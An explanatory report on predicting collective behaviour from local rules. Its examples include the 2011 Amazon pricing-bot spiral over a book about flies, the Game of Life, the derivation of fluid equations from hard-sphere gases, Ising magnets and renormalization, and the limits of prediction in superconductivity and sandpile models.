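# Predicting collective behaviour from local rules in physical systems, machines and AI agents

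## What does it mean to predict a collective from its local rules?

Predicting a collective from its local rules means working out what the whole will do from what each part does. In many systems, the parts respond only to what is near them. A gas molecule changes course when another molecule hits it, and an internet router reacts to the data that reach it over its own cables. Yet a gas has a pressure and the internet has congestion, and no single molecule or router has either.

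Physicists and social scientists have long worked on this task, which they call the micro-to-macro problem. It now arises in artificial intelligence too, because companies run AI agents in groups. An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses messages or actions in response to the text it receives. A developer who has tested one agent would like to know what a thousand of them will do together. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) examines which aspects of a single agent's response one has to measure to predict the group. Researchers can put the same situation to the same agent as often as they need to estimate the probability of each answer, which they can't do with a person. But attempts to predict groups of AI agents are new, and there is a much longer record of predicting systems with simpler parts, such as particles, magnets, robots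 and network equipment.

### Rules, wholes and gain

A local rule specifies what one part does, given only its own state and what it receives from the parts it interacts with. Those parts can be far apart in space. For example, two programs on different continents are neighbours if one reads the other's output.

A macroscopic variable describes the whole, such as density, average opinion or total traffic, and leaves out most of the detail about the parts. Temperature is the standard example. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes it as proportional to the average squared speed of the particles, with a relative uncertainty of about 1/√N for N particles. That is 10% for a hundred particles and 0.1% for a million. A macroscopic variable can therefore be steady while every part moves erratically, which is a large part of why people hope to predict big groups at all. This depends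 on the parts varying more or less independently, because parts that copy one another can all change together, even in a group of a million.

An order parameter is a macroscopic variable that measures that kind of agreement. It is near zero when the parts are disordered and large when they agree or align. In a magnet, each atom acts like a tiny compass needle. If needles pointing up count as +1 and needles pointing down count as −1, their average is close to zero in a hot magnet and well away from zero in a cold one. Rizi puts the change for a fridge magnet at around 450°C. Physicists call such a qualitative change at a critical value a phase transition.

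Feedback gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it passes through a part or a loop. The gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its parts. A disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1, so the whole can change its behaviour abruptly when the gain crosses 1. The same arithmetic applies to epidemics. One case of measles infects about 15 people where nobody is immune. Vaccinating a random fraction v of the population reduces this number to 15 × (1 − v), which drops below 1 when v passes 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. This calculation assumes a well-mixed group, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real contacts cluster, as Rizi points out, so the threshold also depends on who is immune and whom they meet.

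### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In 2011 two simple programs on Amazon produced a collective result that anyone can check with a calculator. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes what happened. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's Berkeley laboratory wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book, *The Making of a Fly*. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

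Eisen kept reloading the page and found that once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. These are the two local rules, and each sets one seller's price from the other's price alone.

If bordeebook's price is b at the start of a round, profnath sets its price to 0.9983b, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983b, or about 1.2684b. Each round therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by about 1.2684, which is the gain of the loop, and after n rounds the price is b × 1.2684ⁿ. Since 1.2684³ is about 2.04, prices double about every three rounds.

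A news report in the AI Incident Database gives bordeebook's opening price as $2,198,177.95. From that one number the two rules yield everything else:

| Move | Calculated price | Eisen's record |
|---|---|---|
| profnath, round 1 | $2,194,441 | none |
| bordeebook, round 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| profnath, round 2 | $2,783,493 | nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of bordeebook |
| bordeebook, round 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
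| bordeebook, round 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to the CNN account in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), so ten is the right number of daily rounds. The calculated price is $41 higher than the actual price of almost $24 million, and rounding in the two factors is enough to explain the difference.

Neither rule looks faulty on its own. The owner of profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition, at $9.98 against a rival's $10.00. Bordeebook's motive is less obvious, since a higher price should lose every sale. Eisen's preferred guess is that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its many good ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed a margin. Such tools were common at the time. *Robo-pricing gone wrong* (Hern, 2012) quotes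 the Financial Times on software that let Amazon sellers keep a price, for example, $1 below a rival's. The spiral came from the interaction between the two programs, so testing either one against a seller with a fixed price would not have revealed it. Against a constant $40, profnath would charge $39.93 and bordeebook $50.82, and neither price would change again. Two copies of profnath's program would push prices down, but so slowly that they would take about 200 rounds to halve.

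The prices would not have kept climbing if bordeebook's markup had been under 0.17%, or if profnath had undercut by more than 21.3%, because the gain would then have been below 1. A price ceiling in either program would also have stopped the climb. With a limit of $100 on bordeebook's price, the two prices settle at $100 and $99.83. Eisen noted that neither program had such a sanity check. Tying one price to something outside the loop, such as the cheapest used copy, would have stopped the climb too. Replacing profnath's percentage discount with a fixed $1 discount would not have helped, because bordeebook's price would still climb from any starting point above about $4.70.

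A person stopped the price spiral. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, as its rule required. Accounts differ on who stepped in. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credits profnath, while UPI (2011) reports Eisen's view that an Amazon worker had probably corrected the prices by hand. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19. The old factors do not produce that figure from the reset prices (they give about $217 and then $275), so something besides the starting point had probably changed. Later, Adweek found profnath out of stock, which ended the loop, and bordeebook's copy at $976.98.

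### Four kinds of prediction

People mean different things when they call a collective predictable. They may mean that we can predict its exact future state, the statistics of its outcomes, or the threshold at which its behaviour changes, or that we can guarantee that something always or never happens. A system can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another.

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that a computer updates in steps, illustrates the difference. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives with two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. For some starting patterns, the exact future is easy to predict. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after a million steps on an otherwise empty grid it will have moved 250,000 cells. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino,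 throws off debris and gliders in all directions. Bedau wrote in *Weak Emergence* (1997) that he knew no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run it.

A collective's statistics can be predictable even when its exact state is not. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) randomly filled a grid of 201 by 201 cells 30 times at each of 101 starting densities, and ran each grid for 5,000 steps. From starting densities between about 7% and 70%, the great majority of runs ended with close to 2.9% of the cells alive, but nobody could predict from this which cells those would be. Below a threshold of about 3% live cells at the start, grids tended to die out completely.

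Runs from only a sample of the possible starting states cannot guarantee how a system will behave. Thirty runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. A guarantee then has to come from reasoning about the rules. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, we can work out from the rules, without any runs, that a square of four live cells on an otherwise empty grid never changes. Each live cell has exactly three live neighbours, so it survives, and no dead cell has more than two, so none comes to life.

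The Amazon loop is unusual because its rules allow nearly every kind of prediction. They give the exact price on any day, a threshold (a gain of 1) and, if someone adds a ceiling, a guarantee that no price of bordeebook's will ever exceed it. Statistics would matter for the marketplace as a whole, for example in estimating what share of all pairs of sellers have factors that multiply to more than 1. Eisen thought it impossible that the laboratory had stumbled on the only case.

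Most systems are only partly predictable. Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence* gives the weather as a typical example. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather well and each season's roughly, but they do not do very well in between. That may be good enough for an engineer, provided the outcome that must be avoided is one that can be predicted.

### Before the fact, after the fact, and by brute force

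It also matters when the prediction came. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, separates logical prediction, in which a scientist calculates a property of the whole solely from the parts and their interactions, from historical prediction, in which someone did so before anyone had observed the property. Much that passes for prediction is what McKenzie calls "post-diction": the experiment came first and guided the theory. (McKenzie's third sense, dynamical prediction, concerns chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow until they spoil any forecast.)

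By this standard, predicting the fly book's price was a mixed success. Anyone who knew both factors could in principle have predicted the climb by multiplying them before the programs met, but Eisen worked them out from the prices after the spiral had begun. He could then forecast the rest of the climb, and wrote of being able to predict the sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, but the rules gave him no way to predict when a person would notice.

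A model fitted afterwards can look much better than it is. Schmickl points out that a standard equation for population growth, with a growth rate and a maximum population as its two adjustable numbers, can describe how the density of live cells settles. But the modeller takes the maximum from the finished runs, so the equation doesn't predict the final density. A mean-field theory, in which each part responds to the average of the others, starts from the cell rules alone. It assumes that every cell is alive with probability p, independently of its neighbours. The density one step later is then 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p), and repeating the calculation from a start of, say, 30% leads to about 37% of cells alive. The true figure is 2.9%, because live cells gather in patterns that the independence assumption ignores.

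Even a theory built up from the parts can match the data for the wrong reasons. McKenzie gives the example of water. Models that treat its molecules as rigid bodies with point charges reproduce the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or vapour, sometimes in impressive detail, although real molecules are not like that. Agreement on a macroscopic variable is therefore weak evidence that the local rule is right. Testing the rule requires a condition that was not used to fit it.

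A simulation avoids the fitting problem if its rules are right, but it has to repeat the system's own steps. The work therefore grows with how far ahead one looks, whereas a theory that gives a formula, such as b × 1.2684ⁿ, takes the same effort for round one thousand as for round ten. A simulation's results also cover only the starting conditions that someone has run. If the real system is as fast as the simulation, one can watch the system instead. But a simulation can run before anyone builds the system, which is often all an engineer needs.

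### Emergence, weak and strong

Writers often call the behaviour of the whole emergent, but they disagree on what the word means. McKenzie counts a property as emergent if the whole has it and the parts do not. Bedau's weak emergence also requires that the property can be derived from the local rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a property weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. The price spiral is emergent by McKenzie's definition and probably by Chalmers's, but not by Bedau's, because a one-line formula can replace the simulation. In these accounts of weak emergence, the behaviour follows in principle from the rules and the starting conditions, which is the sense of "weak" that matters for prediction.

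Strong emergence is the claim that some truths about the whole do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the parts. If a collective had strongly emergent properties, perfect knowledge of every local rule would not be enough to predict them. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and considers the patterns of the Game of Life clearly a case of weak emergence. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and, more seriously, sees no use for it in any working science. Rizi reports that scientists who speak of emergence almost always mean the weak kind.

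Schmickl disagrees, and argues that the long-run density in the Game of Life is strongly emergent because models built from the cell rules fail to predict it. This uses the term too loosely. The 3,030 runs used only the cell rules and random starting grids, so they did derive the density from the rules, though slowly. Schmickl found no good shortcut, which is a serious and common practical obstacle, but this gives no reason to think that the rules leave something out.

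### What counts as non-living

This report counts particles, atoms, molecules outside a cell, robots, network equipment, electrical controllers and computer programs as non-living parts, and cells, animals and people as living ones. Some collectives mix the two. Road traffic consists of machines driven by people, and in most markets people set at least some of the prices. McKenzie describes a city where a loaf of bread nearly always costs between $4 and $5 although no authority fixes the price. This order comes from the local decisions of bakers and shoppers, and nobody has written down the rules they follow. Automated driving and trading replace some of the human decisions in such systems, but not all of them.

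The fly book is also near the border. People chose the two factors and a person ended the episode, but for the ten days in between, two programs responded only to each other. Pricing programs that learn their rules from experience are harder to place, because no seller chose the rules they end up with. Language-model agents are even harder to place. They are computer programs, and so non-living, but their responses come from training on enormous amounts of human writing, and a researcher has to measure the local rule because nobody wrote it down.

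## How do physicists predict gases and magnets from their particles?

Gases and magnets are the collectives that physicists can best predict from their particles. Physicists know the local rule in both cases, but there are far too many particles to follow one by one, so they usually treat each particle as responding to an average of the others. This works extremely well for a thin gas but only roughly for a magnet, mainly because a gas molecule keeps colliding with different molecules, while an atom in a magnet always has the same few neighbours.

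### From colliding spheres to fluid flow

The simplest model of a gas consists of N identical hard spheres. The only local rule is that each sphere flies in a straight line until it touches another, and then the two bounce off each other like billiard balls. If their velocities are v and w before they collide, and ω is the unit vector along the line through their centres, the first sphere leaves with velocity v − [(v − w)·ω]ω and the second with w + [(v − w)·ω]ω. They swap the parts of their velocities that lie along ω, so their total momentum and energy stay the same.

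In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann replaced the individual spheres with a density f(x, v), the share of spheres near position x with velocity near v. Collisions knock some spheres out of velocity v and others into it. The losses depend on how often a sphere with velocity v is about to hit one with velocity w. That depends on the density of pairs, whose own equation depends on triples, and so on up to all N spheres. Boltzmann avoided this chain of equations by assuming that two spheres about to collide are uncorrelated, so that the density of such pairs is the product f(x, v) × f(x, w). The resulting Boltzmann equation has f as its only unknown.

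The same kind of assumption failed badly in the Game of Life, where a cell has the same eight neighbours at every step. It works better in a thin gas because two spheres fly apart after colliding and hit others next. They seldom meet again, and the spheres they hit later have seldom been affected by the same earlier collisions.

The assumption also gives the equation a direction in time. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards, but under Boltzmann's equation a gas only ever moves towards equilibrium. Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that such an equation could not follow from Newton's laws. The direction comes from Boltzmann's assumption that the velocities of two spheres are independent before they collide, but not afterwards, when they do depend on each other. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, describe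 the one-way change as a loss of information, since the details still exist in the correlations among the spheres but f leaves them out.

Physicists get from Boltzmann's equation to fluid flow by adding up mass, momentum and energy over all the velocities at each place. Collisions change none of these totals, so the collision terms cancel and three conservation laws remain. These laws can't yet predict the flow, because the flow of momentum still depends on the full velocity distribution f. But if collisions are frequent, the velocities at each place quickly settle into a bell curve, which depends only on the local density, average velocity and temperature. The conservation laws then involve only these three quantities and become the Euler equations for flow without friction. The next correction adds viscosity and leads to the Navier–Stokes equations.

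In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used this approach to predict that a gas's viscosity should not depend on its density, within wide limits. In a denser gas more molecules carry momentum, but each carries it a proportionally shorter distance before a collision, and the two effects cancel. The result surprised Maxwell, who confirmed it by experiment a few years later.

### What mathematicians have proved

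In 1900 David Hilbert included the problem of deriving the motion of fluids from that of atoms in the sixth problem on his famous list. Mathematicians derived fluid flow from Boltzmann's equation fairly early, at least for smooth flows. Deriving Boltzmann's equation from atoms modelled as spheres was harder, because they had to prove that spheres with a shared history collide too rarely to matter.

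Oscar Lanford proved this in 1975, but only for a small fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions. Bodineau and colleagues put that average at around a billionth of a second for a gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. The proof therefore covers a period too short for most of the particles to collide even once (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The time is limited because Lanford added up the contributions of all possible collision histories. The bound on the contribution from histories with m collisions grows roughly like (Ct)ᵐ, where C is a constant and t is the time, and the sum of these bounds is finite only if t is short.

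Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this limit in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024). They divided a long time into short layers, drew each collision history as a diagram, and cut the diagrams into small pieces to estimate separately. For two spheres to meet again, they must leave earlier collisions in almost exactly the right directions, which reduces the probability of such a history by a factor of some power of the sphere's diameter. The hard part was cutting complicated diagrams so that these small factors outweigh the huge number of diagrams. The result holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution.

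That proof was for infinite space, where the spheres eventually drift apart. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, extended it to a periodic box, where a sphere that leaves on one side comes back on the other, so the same few spheres can collide any number of times. Combining this with existing results on fluids, they proved that the Euler equations and the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations follow from the motion of hard spheres. This completes Hilbert's programme for one kind of gas.

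The proof applies only to an extremely thin gas. It lets the number of spheres N grow and their diameter ε shrink while the collision rate, N × ε² in three dimensions, stays fixed, so the share of the box that the spheres fill, proportional to N × ε³, shrinks to zero. Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics as rigorous but correctly objects that the theorem covers a dilute gas, not a dense fluid. Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, point out that a derivation through Boltzmann's equation can only produce the pressure law of a perfect gas, while the pressure in a real fluid depends on the forces between its molecules. A direct derivation for real fluids is still an open problem, except for models with added random noise and a few special systems. The theorem also excludes shock waves.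 The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) accordingly honours Deng for a derivation "for rarefied gases", and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng* calls the general question of deriving macroscopic laws "essentially unsolved".

The theorem as it stands does not cover even ordinary air. It requires the collision rate multiplied by the length of time to be much smaller than √(log|log ε|), with ε measured in box widths. For molecules in a room about four metres wide, ε is roughly 10⁻¹⁰ and this bound is about 1.8, while the collision rate alone is above ten million. The Navier–Stokes equations are still accepted as a description of draughts. Engineers relied on them long before the proof because experiments had confirmed them.

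Later work has relaxed the assumption of hard spheres. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026) allow particles that repel each other over a short distance, so that a collision takes time and a third particle can join in. They also describe a preprint that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which covers some forces that attract as well as repel but does not give the rate at which the error shrinks. According to Bodineau and colleagues, the problem remains open for more realistic forces, which never reach zero with distance.

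### A gas on a grid

If hard spheres and softer particles lead to the same equations, many details of the local rule can't matter. In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau showed how many of these details can be left out. Their model uses particles on a flat grid where each site has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves to the next site in its direction of travel, and no two particles at a site may have the same direction. If two meet head-on, both turn by 60 degrees, left or right at random. If three meet at equal angles, they go back the way they came. All other particles pass straight through one another.

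No molecule follows these rules, but slow flows in this lattice gas, averaged over many sites, obey the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations once one rescales time to correct a factor that the grid introduces. In an earlier lattice gas by Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau, particles moved in four directions on a square grid, and pairs that collided head-on turned by 90 degrees. It also conserved particle number and momentum, but its large-scale flow did not match that of a fluid.

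The difference comes from symmetry. The way a flow carries its own momentum depends on sums, over all the allowed directions, of products of four velocity components. For the flow to be the same at every angle to the grid, the sum of cₓ⁴ must be three times the sum of cₓ²cᵧ², where cₓ and cᵧ are the two components of a direction. The six directions give 2.25 and 0.75, a ratio of exactly three. The four directions of the square grid give 2 and 0, because each has one component equal to zero. The square grid still meets a weaker condition on products of two components, so sound travels at nearly the same speed in all directions, and tests with sound waves alone would not reveal that the square gas is a poor model of a fluid.

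The three-particle collisions also matter. With head-on collisions alone, the surplus of particles moving one way along each of the grid's three axes would never change. That would give three conserved quantities, but momentum in a plane has only two components, and the extra quantity would make the fluid equations wrong. The rule therefore has to conserve the right quantities and give the particles' motion the right symmetry. Its other details affect the flow only through a few numbers, such as the viscosity.

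### Magnets and the pull of the majority

In a gas the particles move and meet at random. In a magnet they stay in place, and the question is whether they will line up. The standard model, which Ernst Ising studied in the 1920s, gives each atom on a grid one of two values, +1 (up) or −1 (down). Let S be the sum of an atom's neighbours, J the strength of their influence (the coupling), H an outside field that favours up, and T the temperature in units of energy. The atom then points up with probability

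1 / (1 + e^(−2(JS + H)/T)).

At high temperature the atom takes either value almost at random, and at low temperature it almost always follows its neighbours. Physicists also use the two values to represent yes-or-no opinions, with a status quo acting as a bias towards one side (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Opinion dynamics*).

The full model is hard to solve because each neighbour also responds to its own neighbours. Mean-field theory avoids this by replacing S with zm, where z is the number of neighbours and m is the average over all the atoms. It is convenient to write β for zJ/T, which measures the pull of the majority, and h for H/(zJ), which measures the built-in bias. The probability of up becomes 1/(1 + e^(−2β(m + h))). An atom's average value is its probability of up minus its probability of down, which works out as tanh[β(m + h)]. (The function tanh rises in an S-shape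 from −1 to +1 and has slope 1 in the middle.) In a steady state the atoms' average value must be the m that they respond to, so

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

This is the Curie–Weiss equation, which researchers have since applied to groups of AI agents. It is exact for a very large well-mixed group.

With no bias (h = 0), an even split (m = 0) is always a solution. To see whether it lasts, suppose a small majority m appears by chance. The atoms respond with an average of tanh(βm), which is about βm when m is small, so β is the gain of the loop. If β is below 1, the majority dies away. If β is above 1, it grows until the S-curve flattens out. With β = 1.5, for example, a majority of 0.10 becomes 0.15, then 0.22, 0.32 and 0.44, and settles at about 0.86, which means that 93% of the atoms are on one side. A small majority for down ends at −0.86 in the same way, so the local rule predicts that the group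 will take a side but not which one.

This is a phase transition, and m is its order parameter. Just above β = 1, m is about √(3(β − 1)), so it grows continuously from zero but very steeply at first. When β is 1% above the threshold, m is already about 0.17.

### Stuck against the bias

A group with β above 1 can also stay on the side that its bias opposes. For example, with β = 1.5 again and a bias towards down of h = −0.10, a group that starts with nearly all atoms up settles at m = 0.75, still mostly up. A group that starts with most atoms down settles at m = −0.91 under the same bias. The second state is more stable, but the first, which physicists call metastable, can last a very long time. Water that stays liquid below its freezing point is also metastable.

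We can work out how strong the bias has to be to end this. Solving the Curie–Weiss equation for h gives

h = artanh(m)/β − m,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. As the bias against the group gets stronger, m falls, until h reaches its lowest possible value on this branch. At that point the slope of h with respect to m is zero, so 1/[β(1 − m²)] = 1, or m = √(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the formula gives the limit on the size of h:

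h_limit = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 1.5, the square root is 0.577 and its artanh is 0.658, so the limit is 0.577 − 0.658/1.5, or about 0.14. When the bias exceeds this limit, the only solution is on the side it favours, and m jumps from 0.58 to −0.92. The group stays on that side after the bias is removed, and switches back only under a bias of more than 0.14 in the opposite direction.

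The limit again depends on the gain, the factor β(1 − m²) by which a small disturbance around a steady state grows or shrinks each time round the loop. At the limit, the gain reaches 1. With no bias and m = 0.86, it is only about 0.39, so the majority quickly recovers from small shocks.

In a finite group, chance can also carry m over to the other side. If the atoms update one at a time, the typical waiting time in a well-mixed group grows exponentially with its size N. For β = 1.5 and no bias, the exponential factor is about e^(0.115N), which is roughly 3 for ten atoms, 100,000 for a hundred and 10⁵⁰ for a thousand. A small group may therefore switch sides many times during an experiment, while a large one with the same local rule never does. On a grid with a bias, a patch of the favoured side can appear by chance, and it spreads once it is large enough for the bias to outweigh the pull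 of the atoms around its edge. Such a patch needs to form in only one place, so a large grid stays stuck against a bias for much less time than the well-mixed calculation suggests.

### Where the average misleads

The mean-field threshold β = 1 corresponds to a critical temperature of T = zJ. On a square grid each atom has four neighbours, so the predicted value is 4 in units of the coupling J. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly in 1944, and the true value is 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269. Mean-field theory is thus 76% too high. The error depends on the number of dimensions:

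| Grid | Neighbours | Mean-field critical temperature | True critical temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 2 | 0 (no transition) |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.269 |
| Cubic | 6 | 6 | about 4.51 |
| Four-dimensional | 8 | 8 | about 6.68 |

At a temperature of 3 on the square grid, mean-field theory predicts a strong majority of m = 0.78, but there is none. Each atom responds to its four neighbours rather than to the average of the whole grid. Those neighbours may all happen to point against the average, and because neighbouring atoms influence one another, such deviations cluster in patches. With more neighbours, the local average is closer to the global one, so the error gets smaller further down the table. In one dimension, the theory predicts a transition where none exists, because a single reversed link is enough to separate a long stretch of up from a long stretch of down.

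### Renormalization and universality

Physicists needed a method that keeps the patches. In 1966, Leo Kadanoff proposed coarse-graining the grid by replacing each block of atoms with a single larger unit. Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a systematic theory in the early 1970s. Physicists find the rule that the blocks obey, group the blocks into larger blocks, and repeat. This method, called renormalization, shows how the rule changes from one scale to the next.

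For atoms on a line, one can do the calculation by hand. K is the coupling divided by the temperature, and each step removes every second atom. A removed atom contributes a total weight of 2 cosh(2K) if its two neighbours agree and 2 if they disagree. The remaining atoms therefore interact with a new coupling K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K). Starting from K = 1, repeated steps give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The coupling shrinks towards zero however strong it was originally, so atoms far enough apart are effectively independent, and a line has no transition at any temperature above zero.

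On square and cubic grids the calculation needs approximations. A weak coupling still shrinks towards zero, but a strong one grows, and at a critical value between them the rule looks the same at every scale. In three dimensions, each doubling of the block width roughly triples a small deviation from the critical value and halves the typical size of a patch, measured in blocks. The patch size must therefore grow as the deviation shrinks, in proportion to the deviation raised to the power −ln 2/ln 3, or about −0.63. Such powers are called critical exponents.

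Most other details of the local rule, such as a weak influence from second neighbours, matter less and less as the blocks grow. The exponents still depend on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter, and whether the influence is short-range. Systems that share these features have the same exponents even if their rules otherwise differ, which is called universality.

Universality connects magnets with fluids. At a liquid's critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour disappears, just as m does in a magnet. Each small region of the fluid is either dense or thin, much as an atom in a magnet points up or down. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted data for eight substances, including argon, nitrogen and methane. Near the critical point, the density difference shrank roughly as the cube root of the distance from the critical temperature, whereas mean-field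 theory predicts a square root. The table compares theory with later measurements on fluids and on iron fluoride, a crystal whose atoms can point only along one axis. Wertheim and Buchanan measured the first exponent for iron fluoride in 1967, and Belanger and Yoshizawa measured the other two in 1987.

| Critical exponent | Mean-field theory | Three-dimensional Ising model | Fluids | Iron fluoride |
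|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter | 0.5 | 0.326 | about 0.33 | 0.325 |
| Response to a small bias | 1 | 1.237 | about 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Patch size | 0.5 | 0.630 | about 0.63 | 0.64 |

The agreement is impressive for a model that contains neither molecules nor the quantum mechanics of magnetism. Part of it was not predicted in advance, though, because Guggenheim found the cube root decades before the theory explained it. The superfluid transition in helium belongs to a different class, and there the agreement is not perfect. An experiment on the Space Shuttle gave a patch-size exponent of 0.6709, whereas the best calculations give 0.6718. This difference is small but several times larger than the stated errors.

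Universality also covers less than the table may suggest. Ordinary iron is in a different class from iron fluoride because its atoms can point in any direction, and the theoretical exponent for its order parameter is about 0.37. Systems in the same class can have different critical temperatures. Xenon's is about 17°C and water's is 374°C. The class doesn't determine these temperatures, so predicting them, and not just the behaviour near the transition, requires the details of the local rule.

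## When did known physical rules fail to reveal what matter would do?

Physicists have often failed to foresee what a large number of particles would do, even when they knew the rules the particles follow. By the late 1920s they had an equation for electrons and atomic nuclei that covers nearly all ordinary matter. It still took them decades to explain superconductivity, and nobody used the equation to predict the fractional quantum Hall effect before experimenters found it. A well-known model of sandpiles failed instead because it left out a property of the grains. Weather forecasts use good rules but go wrong after a week or two.

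### A known equation and two surprises

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, when the electrical resistance of mercury vanished at about four degrees above absolute zero. Erwin Schrödinger published the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei in 1926. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity 31 years later, in 1957. In their theory, an electron pulls the positive ions around it slightly closer, and this distortion attracts another electron. The electrons form pairs, which share a single quantum state that ordinary collisions can't easily disturb.

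The fractional quantum Hall effect occurs in a thin layer of electrons near absolute zero, in a strong magnetic field. When a current flows along the layer, a voltage appears across it, and the ratio of voltage to current rises in steps as the field gets stronger. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found steps at h/e² divided by a whole number, where h is Planck's constant and e is the electron's charge. Tsui, Stormer and Gossard found fractional steps in 1982, as *Limits of Applicability of the Composite Fermion Model* recounts. One was at three times h/e², which is h/e² divided by 1/3 instead of a whole number. To explain this, Robert Laughlin proposed in 1983 that the electrons form a quantum state in which they avoid one another in a coordinated way and a disturbance can carry exactly a third of an electron's charge.

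In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same simple laws, but rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that one can start from those laws and work out everything else. He used superconductivity as an example. By his count, physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had every law they needed.

Anderson argues that the gap arises because large systems often lack the symmetry of the laws that govern them. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom on top of three hydrogens. The laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image, so the molecule cannot stay permanently in either form, and the nitrogen passes through the hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips. The same laws apply to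 sugar, but a chemist can no longer predict the molecule's shape from their symmetry. A large magnet stays magnetised in one direction for a similar reason. The broken symmetry in superconductors was of a kind that nobody had imagined, so nobody was looking for it.

Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, pointed out that nobody can solve the known equation accurately for more than about ten particles. If it takes N numbers to describe one particle, it takes Nᵏ to describe k of them, so with N = 100, ten particles need 10²⁰. Physicists rely on approximations instead, which Laughlin and Pines called "art keyed to experiment" and considered least reliable where there are no experiments to guide them. They also argued that an approximate calculation can't establish an exact result, such as the value h/e² that measurements on ordinary semiconductor samples give very accurately.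 They concluded that these exact results follow from "higher organizing principles", which would hold even if the underlying equation were different.

A reductionist can reply that the explanations did come from the known rules. The 1957 theory uses only electrons, ions and the familiar forces between them. Laughlin's quantum state is made of ordinary electrons that repel one another, and for a handful of electrons it closely matches nearly exact solutions of the equation. Anderson would agree with this. But Laughlin and Pines wrote that there is no deductive link at all, which is harder to defend. Physicists can deduce an exact result from a symmetry without solving the equation, as Laughlin did in 1981 for von Klitzing's whole-number steps. Their limit of ten particles applies to methods that store the full quantum state, which other methods avoid doing. In 2017 theorists calculated that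 a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct at around 280 K under about two million atmospheres. Two years later, experimenters found that it superconducted at about 250 K, at a somewhat lower pressure.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a deduction. In his Nobel lecture, *Fractional quantization*, Laughlin denied that anyone can rigorously deduce such effects from the equations of motion. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer had used a less strict method. They guessed the form of the state and checked that it accounted for the measurements. That is a good explanation, but they could make the guess only because experiments had shown what needed explaining. Once physicists had the right description of the whole, new predictions came quickly. In 1962 Brian Josephson predicted that a current would flow without a voltage between two superconductors separated by a thin insulator,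 and experimenters saw this within a year. Anderson thought that Josephson would probably not have found the effect without understanding the broken symmetry.

### The sandpile model and real sand

Patches of all sizes appear in a magnet only if someone sets the temperature to its critical value. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, proposed that many systems reach a critical state without such tuning, and illustrated this with a model sandpile. Each site on a grid holds a number of units, which represents the local slope of the pile. If the number exceeds a limit K, the site topples, losing four units and passing one to each of its four neighbours. This can push the neighbours over the limit too. Units that cross the edge of the grid are lost.

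On a three-by-three grid with K = 3 and three units on every site, adding one unit to the centre causes ten topplings, and 12 of the 28 units leave the grid. The next unit added to the centre causes none. So the same small disturbance can have a large effect or no effect, depending on how earlier avalanches have left the units arranged.

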